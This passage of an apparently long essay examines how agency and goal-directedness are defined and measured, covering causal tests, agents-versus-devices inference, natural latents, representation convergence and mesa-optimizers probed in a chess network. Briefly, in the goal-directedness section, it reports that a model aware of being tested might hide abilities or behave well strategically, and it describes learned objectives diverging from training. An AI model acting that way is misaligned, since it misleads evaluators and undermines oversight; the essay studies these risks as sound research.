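1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, change one of the two and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanisms.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, take the ordinary variable that belongs to the first one and cut it off from its effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, so its position was only a means to something else. The mouse's response to where the cheese is survives this check, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the diagram.
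3. Cut the responding variable off from its effects too. A mouse whose choices made no difference would have no reason to change them, so a response that continues anyway is not a decision.
4. If an arrow survives the check in step 2 and disappears in step 3, label the variable at its start a goal and the one at its end a decision.

In the example, this labels the mouse's choice a decision and getting the cheese its goal, while its position is neither.

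The procedure can also correct mistakes about real systems. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But engineers usually build such a model from records of people's clicks. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the recommender may still be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

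They prove that the procedure finds exactly the right decisions and goals, but only under several assumptions. The proof assumes, for instance, that agents always choose the best available policy and that only decisions respond in the way that steps 2 and 3 check for. The second assumption excludes by stipulation anything that responds like an agent without being one. The proof therefore shows that the experiments will find systems that fit the definition, but gives no independent evidence that the definition is right. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) still builds on the definition in its account of "functional agency", which concerns what a system does and not whether it has experiences. The paper also notes that the AI community sets much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans.

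### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take a different approach, which they trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that people can predict some things by treating them as if they had beliefs and desires, while physics works better for others. Newton's laws are easier to use for a falling stone, for example, because if we said that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a curve. Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation, in which an observer watches a system and compares two explanations of what it does. The system could be a device, which follows a rule for turning inputs into outputs, or an agent, which does whatever best serves some goal.

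In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. Suppose the triangle moves right five times along an empty corridor, with the red balloon ahead of it and the other three behind it.

If the triangle is a device, it has a rule for what to do when it is moving right with nothing in front of it. The observer doesn't know the rule, so she starts by giving each of the four possible moves a probability of 1/4, and raises the probability of moving right each time she sees it. The five moves get probabilities of 1/4, 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8, which multiply to 1/56.

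If the triangle is an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and usually makes the best move for getting there. The observer doesn't know how often it does so. If its goal is the red balloon, the five moves get probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which multiply to 1/6. The chance that its goal is the red balloon and not one of the others is 1/4, which brings the result down to 1/24. (The other balloons add almost nothing.)

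The observer began by thinking that an agent and a device were equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the triangle is an agent is now

(1/24) ÷ (1/24 + 1/56) = 0.7.

Now suppose the corridor bends. The triangle meets a wall, turns upwards and makes four more moves towards the red balloon. If the triangle is a device, the observer has to work out its rules for two new situations, so the probability of all ten moves falls to 1/56 × 1/4 × 1/35 = 1/7,840. If it is an agent, she has nothing new to work out, because every move is still the best one for reaching the same balloon, and the probability falls only to 1/44. She should now be over 99 per cent sure that the triangle is an agent. If it kept going round a loop instead, the same few rules would keep predicting its moves, and she would soon decide it was a device.

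In the paper, when the triangle went straight to a balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was only 36 steps away, because a device would have been unlikely to get there at all. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, it was almost certainly a device. After 100 random moves, the probability that it was a device was 92 per cent, although neither explanation predicted those moves well. So a classification of "device" may mean only that the goals under consideration predicted the moves slightly worse than a set of rules did.

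### A thermostat, a bottle cap and a frozen policy

The two tests give the same result for people, who both pursue goals and change their behaviour when they learn that it has stopped working, but different results for simpler systems.

A thermostat switches on a heater when a room gets too cold. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Kenton and colleagues don't consider the thermostat an agent because it does not adapt to the change. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues consider the thermostat together with the process that created it to be an agent.

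Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the borderline between device and agent, because "heat the room when it is cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. A simplified version of their calculation shows how easily the classification can change. Suppose an observer sees the thermostat respond correctly to a cold room ten times and to a warm room ten times. If it is treated as a device, the observer has two rules to learn, and the probability of this behaviour is 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. If it is treated as an agent whose only possible goal is the chosen temperature, it has made the best choice 20 times in a row, and the probability is 1/21. The thermostat is therefore probably an agent (85 per cent). If the observer had also considered five other goals, all equally likely in advance and all bad at predicting what it did, the same behaviour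 would have a probability of only 1/126 for an agent, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent would fall to 49 per cent.

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle effectively. If the neck of the bottle were wider, the cap would fall off, so it fails the adaptation test, like the rock in the pipe, though the company that makes the caps would pass. The comparison between agents and devices can't settle whether the cap is an agent. A cap can only stay where it is, so both explanations predict its behaviour perfectly, and the probability stays at 50 per cent. Kenton and colleagues criticise this earlier test because it reveals little about systems with very few possible behaviours and may classify something that is useful by accident as an agent.

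The clearest disagreement is over a trained policy that no longer learns. Orseau and colleagues discuss the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Describing how the network works would take a huge table of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short and predicts its moves well. They think this is a strong reason to treat the network as an agent, even if it only reacts to the board and never looks ahead. Kenton and colleagues say such a policy is generally not an agent, because it would not change if its actions started to have different effects. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would keep taking territory and lose. Training under the new rules would have produced a different network, so they count the training process as the agent.

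| System | Would it adapt? | Does a goal predict it better than rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, but its designers would | Borderline, and it depends on the goals considered |
| Bottle cap | No, but its makers would | No evidence either way |
| Frozen Go policy | No, but the training process would | Yes |

Both answers about the Go network are useful. An opponent should expect it to try to win, but anyone predicting what it will do after the rules change should not expect it to find a new way of winning. Recent language models are a less clear case, because their weights can stay fixed while they respond to new information. If such a model reads that two buttons have swapped functions and then presses the other one, it has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions without being retrained.

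Kornblith's animals raise the same difficulty. A turtle hatchling that crawls towards a hotel's lights keeps going even though they don't lead to the sea. Natural selection might eventually produce hatchlings that ignore hotels, but the species would then have adapted, rather than any individual hatchling. Kornblith also relies on the history of a species to explain why its members have reliable capacities, but he attributes knowledge to individual animals. A strict version of the adaptation test would treat many of those animals as it treats the thermostat.

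### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat agency as a matter of degree, not a yes-or-no question. They think a system is goal-directed to the extent that a goal helps predict what it does. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time.

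To measure this, they imagine a range of mice that all want cheese but differ in competence, from one that moves at random to one that never makes a mistake. Each is as random as it can be for its level of success, so that the model assumes nothing about it except its goal and its competence. They pick the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one, which in this case also goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Then they work out how much better it predicts the real mouse's moves than tossing a coin would, using the average logarithm of the probability that each method gives to what the mouse actually does:

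(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its success at avoiding the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than the first mouse's success at reaching it.

If a system's goal is unknown, a computer can search for the goal that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. When the target was a single square, a perfect player scored 37.8 for the goal of reaching it. When the target covered two to four squares, perfect players scored only 17 to 21, because a larger target is easier to reach. But the players always headed for the nearest part of the target, and when the computer could choose a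 narrower goal that fitted this habit, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. So the goal that best explains a system's behaviour may not be the one its designers gave it.

MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the causal definition because Kenton and colleagues never say what makes something a mechanism variable. The same mouse can be drawn in a diagram with or without mechanism variables, and the discovery procedure finds an agent only in the diagram that has them. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure avoids this problem, but its score for the bottle cap also depends on how we draw the diagram. If staying put is the cap's only option, it scores 0. If the cap could also have come off, staying put is the better of two options and the cap gets the top score of 0.69.

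Their measure also depends on the situations in which somebody observes the system. A mouse that learned to find cheese by following a lamp may seem to want cheese until somebody moves the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate real goals from those that only happen to predict behaviour.

Another problem is that success depends on ability as well as on goals. A weak player may want to win as much as a strong one. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues therefore measured how well language models did on separate parts of a task, used this to predict how well they would do on the whole task if they fully used their abilities, and compared the prediction with the actual results. For example, a model might measure blocks carefully when that is its only task, but guess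 their heights when building a tower. This counts as a lack of goal-directedness, because the model did not use an ability it had. Most of the models they tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed, though much stronger models have appeared since.

The comparison gets harder to interpret as models improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with bad goals may behave well because doing so is useful to it. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with measurements of the model's internals. A model that could tell it was being tested might also hide some of its abilities, and its low score would then be the result of pursuing a goal.

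### What the tests take for granted

All of these tests require someone to choose the variables first. Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on this choice. If the researcher leaves the cheese out of the mouse's diagram, the procedure will identify the mouse's goal as being in a particular square. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore be of little use.

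The causal test also requires an experimenter to change how the world works and give the system time to adapt. This is easy in a simulation but difficult almost everywhere else. The experimenter must decide how long to wait, since a mouse might adapt in an hour, while a species might take ten thousand years.

Tests that use prediction need a set of candidate goals. In the experiments of Orseau and colleagues, the only goals in the model were four balloons. One triangle turned whenever it came to a wall, and the test classed it as a device, though they admit that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls. Including every possible goal would not help, because any behaviour fits some goal perfectly. Researchers can give complicated goals a lower probability in advance, but how complicated a goal is depends on the language used to describe it.

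Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse wants cheese in general, a particular piece of cheese, or just an end to its hunger. They add that researchers who study animal behaviour have the same problem. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that an animal that approaches food need not intend to get it, and that only strictly controlled experiments can show whether it does.

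Experiments can answer some of these questions. If a mouse that has just eaten its fill still runs to the cheese, it is not simply trying to end its hunger. A measurement can also depend on a choice and still be objective. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, but once we have chosen, there is a fact about how fast it is going. Rajcic and Søgaard are more convincing when they say that a score describes how well a model fits a system and does not by itself reveal a goal inside the system.

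Researchers have not agreed on one set of criteria, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects many that they now use. In one of these, Chiappetta and Mahari rate AI systems on how intentional their behaviour is, taking their definition of intentionality from American case law and philosophical texts about intent. Their approach is closer to Goldman's than to Kornblith's because it begins with the concept that people already use.

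Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera's work most resembles the rock collector's. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, Xu and Rivera began without a definition of a goal. They trained networks in two ways, expecting one of them to make the networks more goal-directed, and then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their internal activity. If the classifier also worked on other kinds of networks, that would be some evidence that goal-directed networks have something in common internally.

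Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that systems with the same goal share a physical state, because they may pursue it in very different ways. Cockram doubts for much the same reason that everything that knows something shares a physical state. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' raw weights could not tell which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who looked at activity rather than weights. Two networks with different weights can do exactly the same thing, so a better description of the networks might still reveal what those trained on the same task have in common.

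## Natural abstractions and whether agency is one

Every test for agency depends on a choice of variables. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, thinks this choice is more constrained than it looks. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most systems have a few summaries that almost any learner would end up using. If agency is one of them, people can study it without first agreeing on a definition, as chemists did with gold.

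A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but you can predict most of what it will do to a balloon from its pressure, volume and temperature. The hypothesis makes three claims about summaries like these:

1. Most physical systems have them. Far away from a system, or much later, only a small part of the information about it still matters.
2. Many different kinds of learner will find approximately the same ones.
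3. The concepts people use every day are mostly among them.

The first claim could be true without the others. A system might have several equally good summaries, with different learners using different ones. Or, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out, two networks could converge on a distinction that people have no adequate concept for. The third claim also has exceptions. A zoologist from another planet would be unlikely to divide animals into kosher and non-kosher unless she wanted to predict what observant Jews eat.

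### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make the hypothesis more precise by defining a natural latent. They divide a system into parts and require two things:

- *Mediation:* the parts are independent given the latent. Once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one part by looking at another.
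- *Redundancy:* you can work out the latent from any one of the parts.

For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent over well-separated regions of the gas. You can measure it in any region, and once you know it, the exact motions of the molecules in one region don't help you predict those in another.

Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The coin's chance of landing heads is 0.6, and the batches contain 612 and 589 heads. Somebody who doesn't know the bias can learn a lot about the second batch from the first, because after seeing 612 heads they should expect roughly 600 more. Once they know the bias, they can learn nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. It meets the redundancy condition only approximately, because an estimate of the bias from 1,000 flips has an error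 of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The two batches here give estimates of 0.612 and 0.589.

The division into batches matters because a single flip gives almost no information about the bias. The bias is therefore not a natural latent over individual flips.

Wentworth and Lorell measure how far redundancy can fail by using a simpler fact, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. They assume every bias is equally likely at the start. Somebody who has seen only the second batch can nearly always answer correctly, unless the coin is almost fair. The bias is within 0.03 of a half about 6 per cent of the time, and the answer is then close to a toss-up, with nearly one bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty should therefore be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

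Their first theorem is that a latent that meets the mediation condition determines anything that meets the redundancy condition. Both batches show whether heads was more common, and the bias is the only link between them, so somebody who knows the bias should be able to work out the answer. In this case the theorem guarantees that their uncertainty about it is at most about 0.12 bits.

The main theorem is about two observers, Alice and Bob, and has two assumptions:

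1. They divide what they observe into the same two parts, and they agree on the probability of every possible observation of those parts.
2. Each of them explains the observations with a latent that makes the two parts independent.

Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. "A function of" means that anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can calculate Alice's. If the conditions hold only approximately, the conclusion also holds approximately.

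The "if" half follows from the first theorem. The "only if" half holds because Bob may use a list of every flip in the first batch as his latent. Given the list, the first batch is fully known, so it is trivially independent of the second. Alice must be able to calculate her latent from this list, and therefore from the first batch alone. Bob could also have used a list of the second batch, so she must be able to calculate her latent from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

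The theorem guarantees that translation is possible even with this odd version of Bob, but it doesn't guarantee that he has the concept being translated. Alice can calculate the coin's bias from what he has memorised, though he may never have thought about bias. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to use natural latents, because a natural latent contains the least information that suffices, but they present this as an intuition, not a proof. They also note that many systems have no natural latent. We still need observation to find out how common natural latents are and whether human concepts are among them.

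### Natural latents and property clusters

Tigers, which form a property cluster on Boyd's account of natural kinds, may also have a natural latent. Suppose two large reserves each contain hundreds of tigers. A biologist could work out the typical tiger genome from either group, and once she knew it, examining the tigers in one reserve would tell her little more about those in the other.

The two accounts agree about tigers, but for different reasons. Boyd requires a causal process that keeps the properties together. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions involve only probabilities, so a natural latent need not be a kind or even a category. For example, the bias of a single coin is a natural latent, though it is only a fact about that coin.

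Different discoveries would also count against the two accounts. A critic of Boyd's account of tigers would have to show that nothing keeps tigers' properties together, or that predictions about new tigers often fail. A critic of the natural latent could look for a correlation between the parts that remains once the latent is known. If tigers in both reserves grew unusually large in the same years because of the weather, the genome alone would not make the two groups independent. The critic could also look for a part from which nobody could recover the latent. If one box of jade were all jadeite and another all nephrite, nobody could work out a shared chemical composition from either box.

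In Kornblith's plover example, the reliability of a plover's eyesight does better on this test than her knowledge that a particular fox is nearby. Her reliability is like the coin's bias. We could estimate it from either of two long series of sightings, and once we knew it, her successes in one series would barely help us predict those in the other. But we could not work out from her other sightings whether she knows about this fox. Boyd's account led to a similar result.

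### Who chooses the parts?

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's early results and criticised his research programme. They objected that his theorems applied only to infinitely large systems, ignored how a mind would encode an abstraction, and depended on the choice of variables. They also worried that he had run few experiments on a claim he considered mostly empirical.

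Wentworth accepted most of this, and the 2025 theorem answers the first objection, because it gives error bounds for finite systems. But he resisted the objection about variables. He argued that things mostly interact with what is near them, so physics already strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, and nobody would choose a variable that mixed the states of five distant patches of space. The critics answered that physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it. This description is reasonable, even though every variable in it depends on all the particles. The new theorem doesn't resolve this disagreement, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the parts.

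Another objection is that the best summary depends on the observer. Somebody who wants to know whether a tyre will burst needs to know the pressure, but somebody who cares only about the position of one molecule does not. Wentworth replied that the second person couldn't find a more useful summary, because molecules collide so chaotically that nobody could predict where one will be much later without extraordinarily precise measurements. For anybody with ordinary instruments, pressure, volume and temperature contain nearly all the information that will still be useful. The critic who had raised the example then pointed out that this makes the abstraction depend on the observer's instruments. *Abstractions are not Natural* discusses many of the same points.

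The critic is right. The 2025 theorem assumes this dependence, because Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the same observations. That assumption is plausible for two people, and fairly plausible for a person and a network that has learned from human writing and photographs. It is much less plausible for a person and a network that has only processed radio signals. Wentworth also argues that learners with different goals will need many of the same abstractions, because nearly any goal requires them to understand and control their surroundings. But two learners may pursue their goals by such different means that they never need to learn the same things.

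### Do separately trained networks converge?

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason they give is that fewer ways of representing the world are suitable for many tasks than for a few. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed best on a range of tasks also represented images most alike.

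Huh and colleagues also compared vision networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly, and they did the same for each caption with a language model. The score is the proportion of these neighbours that match. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

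Part of the apparent trend may come from the size of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that wider networks can get higher scores on some measures even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the whole arrangement of the items, but stayed at about 0.85 on one that compares neighbours. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are close to one another, but not on the overall arrangement.

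Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may just be another vehicle, because the collection contains nothing more similar. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far larger collections, using one vision network and one language model:

| Size of collection | Match among the ten nearest | Match on the single nearest |
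|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a large collection, the vision network might pick out a car in the same pose, while the language model picks out a caption about the same model of car. Both distinguish cars from other things, but they differ on which cars are most alike. Two vision networks, by contrast, continued to agree as the collection grew.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies seem to conflict because their tests differ in strength. The ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024, so Koepke and colleagues set a harder test. When the number of neighbours grows with the collection, the score stays fairly stable. Shi and colleagues also found that the correction of Gröger and colleagues can remove a trend because of how it handles the best match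 among layers. For one family of language models, it turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they consider it an open question whether the overall arrangements are converging.

Shi and colleagues also criticise *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which joined all the items into a tree using the shortest possible links. It found that better networks agreed more about which items were linked, but much less about the distances between them, and took this as evidence that the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. But according to Shi and colleagues, about 88 per cent of the links that the trees shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the neighbour test.

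Some of the similarity between networks may have nothing to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. Shared architecture evidently accounts for part of the similarity between language models, but it would not easily explain why better language models match vision networks more closely. Shared data could explain that, since people choose both what to photograph and what to write about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that even real convergence would not by itself show that networks are recovering the structure of reality, because they could be picking up the same spurious correlations.

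None of these studies tests for natural latents directly. Two networks could contain the same natural latent and still arrange their representations differently. Similarly, a library that shelves its books by author will have different books next to each other than one that shelves by subject, but a visitor can find out who wrote a book in either. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that modern networks largely share their internal representations. The later studies support a weaker claim, that networks share broad categories. A more direct test would start with a candidate latent, check that it meets the two conditions, and try to recover it from each network.

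### Selection theorems

Wentworth's interest in agency came from examples such as how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar, which he describes in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the AXRP podcast. The bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists say that it gathers information and makes decisions, but their models of it contain only chemical reactions. Wentworth wants a way to get from those reactions to goals and beliefs.

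Financial markets gave Wentworth a reason to change the theory. Some theorems seem to imply that if nobody can extract free money from a system by trading with it, the system must act as though it had one fixed set of preferences. Extracting free money from a market is very hard, but the rate at which a market will exchange Apple shares for Google shares depends on which traders have become rich so far. Wentworth concluded that the theorems had left something out. Like Kornblith's rock collector, he let a sample correct his ideas, but he could equally have rejected the sample and concluded that markets are not agents.

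Wentworth also looks for selection theorems, his term for results about what structure a system must have if selection or training has made it perform well. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove one in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each with up to *n* steps. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far it can fall short. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent can see the whole state and choose between at least two actions, and that it can get from any state to any other.

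To simplify their proof, suppose a robot has to push a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. At the start, the robot must commit to one of two ways of achieving its goal. Either the door opens more than 50 times in 100 pushes, or it opens 50 times or fewer. A competent robot will choose the first. If we raise the dividing line from 50 to 90, it will choose the second. Its choice changes at about 70, so we can work out the probability that the door opens just by watching which option the robot takes as we move the line.

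Richens and colleagues prove that anybody can recover the probability *P* of every such event from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If the true probability is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals of 100 steps, and 0.007 for one that can handle 10,000. So even an agent that fails often must contain an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. This does not apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work, and Richens and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to infer anything about the probabilities from its choices.

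They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The models became more accurate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe.

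The theorem matters for natural kinds because it connects two properties that people associate with agents. If a system can achieve many long goals, we can infer that it also contains a model of its environment, and a good category should support inferences like this. However, the theorem applies only to systems that can take on many goals, which excludes *E. coli*. Richens and colleagues also stress that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or establish what the agent knows. Like Bob with his list of flips, an agent may contain information without having the corresponding concept.

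### Why all the crabs?

Dennett's view that an agent is whatever we can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it seems to make agency subjective. In *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, Wentworth accepts this but thinks we still need to explain why people agree so much about what is an agent. Wentworth compares this to the evolution of crabs. Several lineages of crustaceans evolved into crabs separately, so biologists need to explain why the animals look so similar. In the case of agency, nearly everybody thinks that humans are agents and rocks are not, and people who disagree about a harder case usually accept the same sort of evidence. Wentworth usually explains such agreement by saying that people are recognising a real structure that is useful to recognise for many purposes.

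He adds that researchers should check whether people agree, because they may not. He suspects, for example, that people mean very different things by "consciousness". He advises researchers to ask people for examples instead of definitions, since people usually describe their own concepts badly. Kornblith would approve of this advice, but he would then study the examples themselves.

People's agreement about agency is weaker evidence than the crabs' similarity, because the crabs come from separate lineages while the people all belong to one species. People may agree because they inherited the same habit of seeing agents, which also leads them to see motives in cartoon triangles. Wentworth could reply that the habit evolved because it was useful, and that it was useful because there really are agents. That is plausible for predators and rivals, but it gives little reason to trust the habit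 when people apply it to a language model. Agreement between people and very different learners would be better evidence.

### Is agency a natural kind?

The case against agency being a natural abstraction starts with human behaviour, which comes from a mix of impulses, emotions, habits and rules of thumb, no single part of which is the agent. Derek Parfit held a similar view of personal identity, that "the same person" is a convenient summary of facts about such things as memory and character, and can break down in strange cases. "Agent" may likewise summarise facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. The summary works well for people but could mislead us about AI, because someone who thinks that agency has a single nature may expect AI systems to develop towards its perfect form, pursuing one goal ever more consistently. Wentworth does regard the ideal agent as a limit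 that real agents approach, with humans closer to it than *E. coli* and *E. coli* closer than a rock.

Defenders of agency reply that this argument only counts against the theory that agents maximise a single quantity, since a person with conflicting habits is still an agent. They also ask what standard a natural kind has to meet. If it only has to be useful in science, agency qualifies as easily as many categories in biology, but so does nearly every other category that scientists find useful.

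A better reply is that agents form a loose cluster and, like tigers, need no sharp definition. Animals that pursue goals also tend to keep track of their surroundings and change their behaviour when it stops working. Natural selection explains why, since an animal that can move and sense benefits from having all of these abilities. Boyd's account requires this sort of explanation.

The reply is less convincing for machines, because engineers can build one ability without the others. The frozen Go network pursues a goal but does not adapt. A network that predicts the weather has a detailed model of its surroundings but no goal for them. Richens and colleagues have shown that general competence requires a model, but a system can have a model and be competent only at prediction. So agency could be a good natural kind among animals and a poor one among AI systems.

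One commenter on Wentworth's post expects "agency" to divide into several concepts, each as objective as heat. Disputed cases would fit some of these concepts and not others. Agency would then be more like jade, which is two different minerals, than like gold, which is a single element. Researchers could test this by measuring goal pursuit, adaptation and modelling separately in many kinds of trained system and checking how well they can predict one from the others.

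## The search for optimizers inside trained networks

The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo behaves as if its goal were to win at Go. It might pick its moves by searching through possible continuations and comparing them, or by recognising good positions at a glance, as an experienced player often does. Both methods can produce the same moves, so they are hard to tell apart by testing behaviour. Some researchers therefore look inside trained networks for the search process.

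### What a mesa-optimizer is

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as plans or actions, for those that score highly on an objective that it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. If training produces a network that runs a search of its own, they call that network a mesa-optimizer. (They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".)

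Some researchers worry that a trained network's objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose a network is rewarded for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. A network that searches for routes to red things will do just as well in training as one that searches for routes to doors. But in a building with blue doors and red fire extinguishers, the network that searches for red things will skilfully find its way to the extinguishers.

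The definition is about structure, not behaviour, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer because it does not search. To show that a network is a mesa-optimizer, a researcher would have to show that it represents several possibilities and scores them by an objective it contains, and that the scores affect what it does. Even this might not identify the systems that Hubinger and colleagues worry about. They assume that a system that searches will have coherent goals, but admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having such goals.

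### Probes and interventions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts some fact from these numbers. Suppose a network plays a box-pushing game and has two activations for a certain square. A researcher records thousands of games, notes when a box later moved up from that square, and fits a formula that gives a high score in those cases. If the formula is twice the first activation minus the second, activations of 0.5 and 1 give a score of 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, which doesn't favor either outcome.

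If a probe predicts well, the activations contain the information, but the probe may have done most of the computation needed to extract it. Researchers check this by training the same kind of probe on an untrained network or on the raw input. If that probe predicts much worse, the trained network has made the information easier to read. The network may still not use the information, just as Flint's go-kart doesn't use the sensor data stored on its hard drive.

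To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers change the activations and watch what the network does. In the example, they could add 2 to the first number and subtract 1 from the second, which raises the score from 0 to 5. If the network now pushes the box up, the probe has found something that affects its behaviour. Researchers can also set activations to zero or copy them from a run on a different input, which is called activation patching. Any large enough disturbance will change what a network does, so they need controls here too, such as an equally large change in a random direction.

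### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. The engine normally explores future positions with a separate search program, but the study used only the network that proposes moves. This network has separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores on a particular square.

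Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which the network was likely to look ahead. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, dropped those that a weaker network could solve, and kept those that Leela's network solved, which left about 22,500. In one of these, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black takes it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

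If the network looks ahead, it should store something important on h4 before it chooses the knight move. To test this, they made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. Each change altered the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In one of the later layers, copying the activations for the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Leaving out the first move's destination and the altered square, the other square with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

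A probe also correctly predicted where the third move would land 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. Jenner and colleagues found that, of about 1.5 million numbers that control how information moves between squares, one often carries it from the third move's destination back to the first's. Setting that number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

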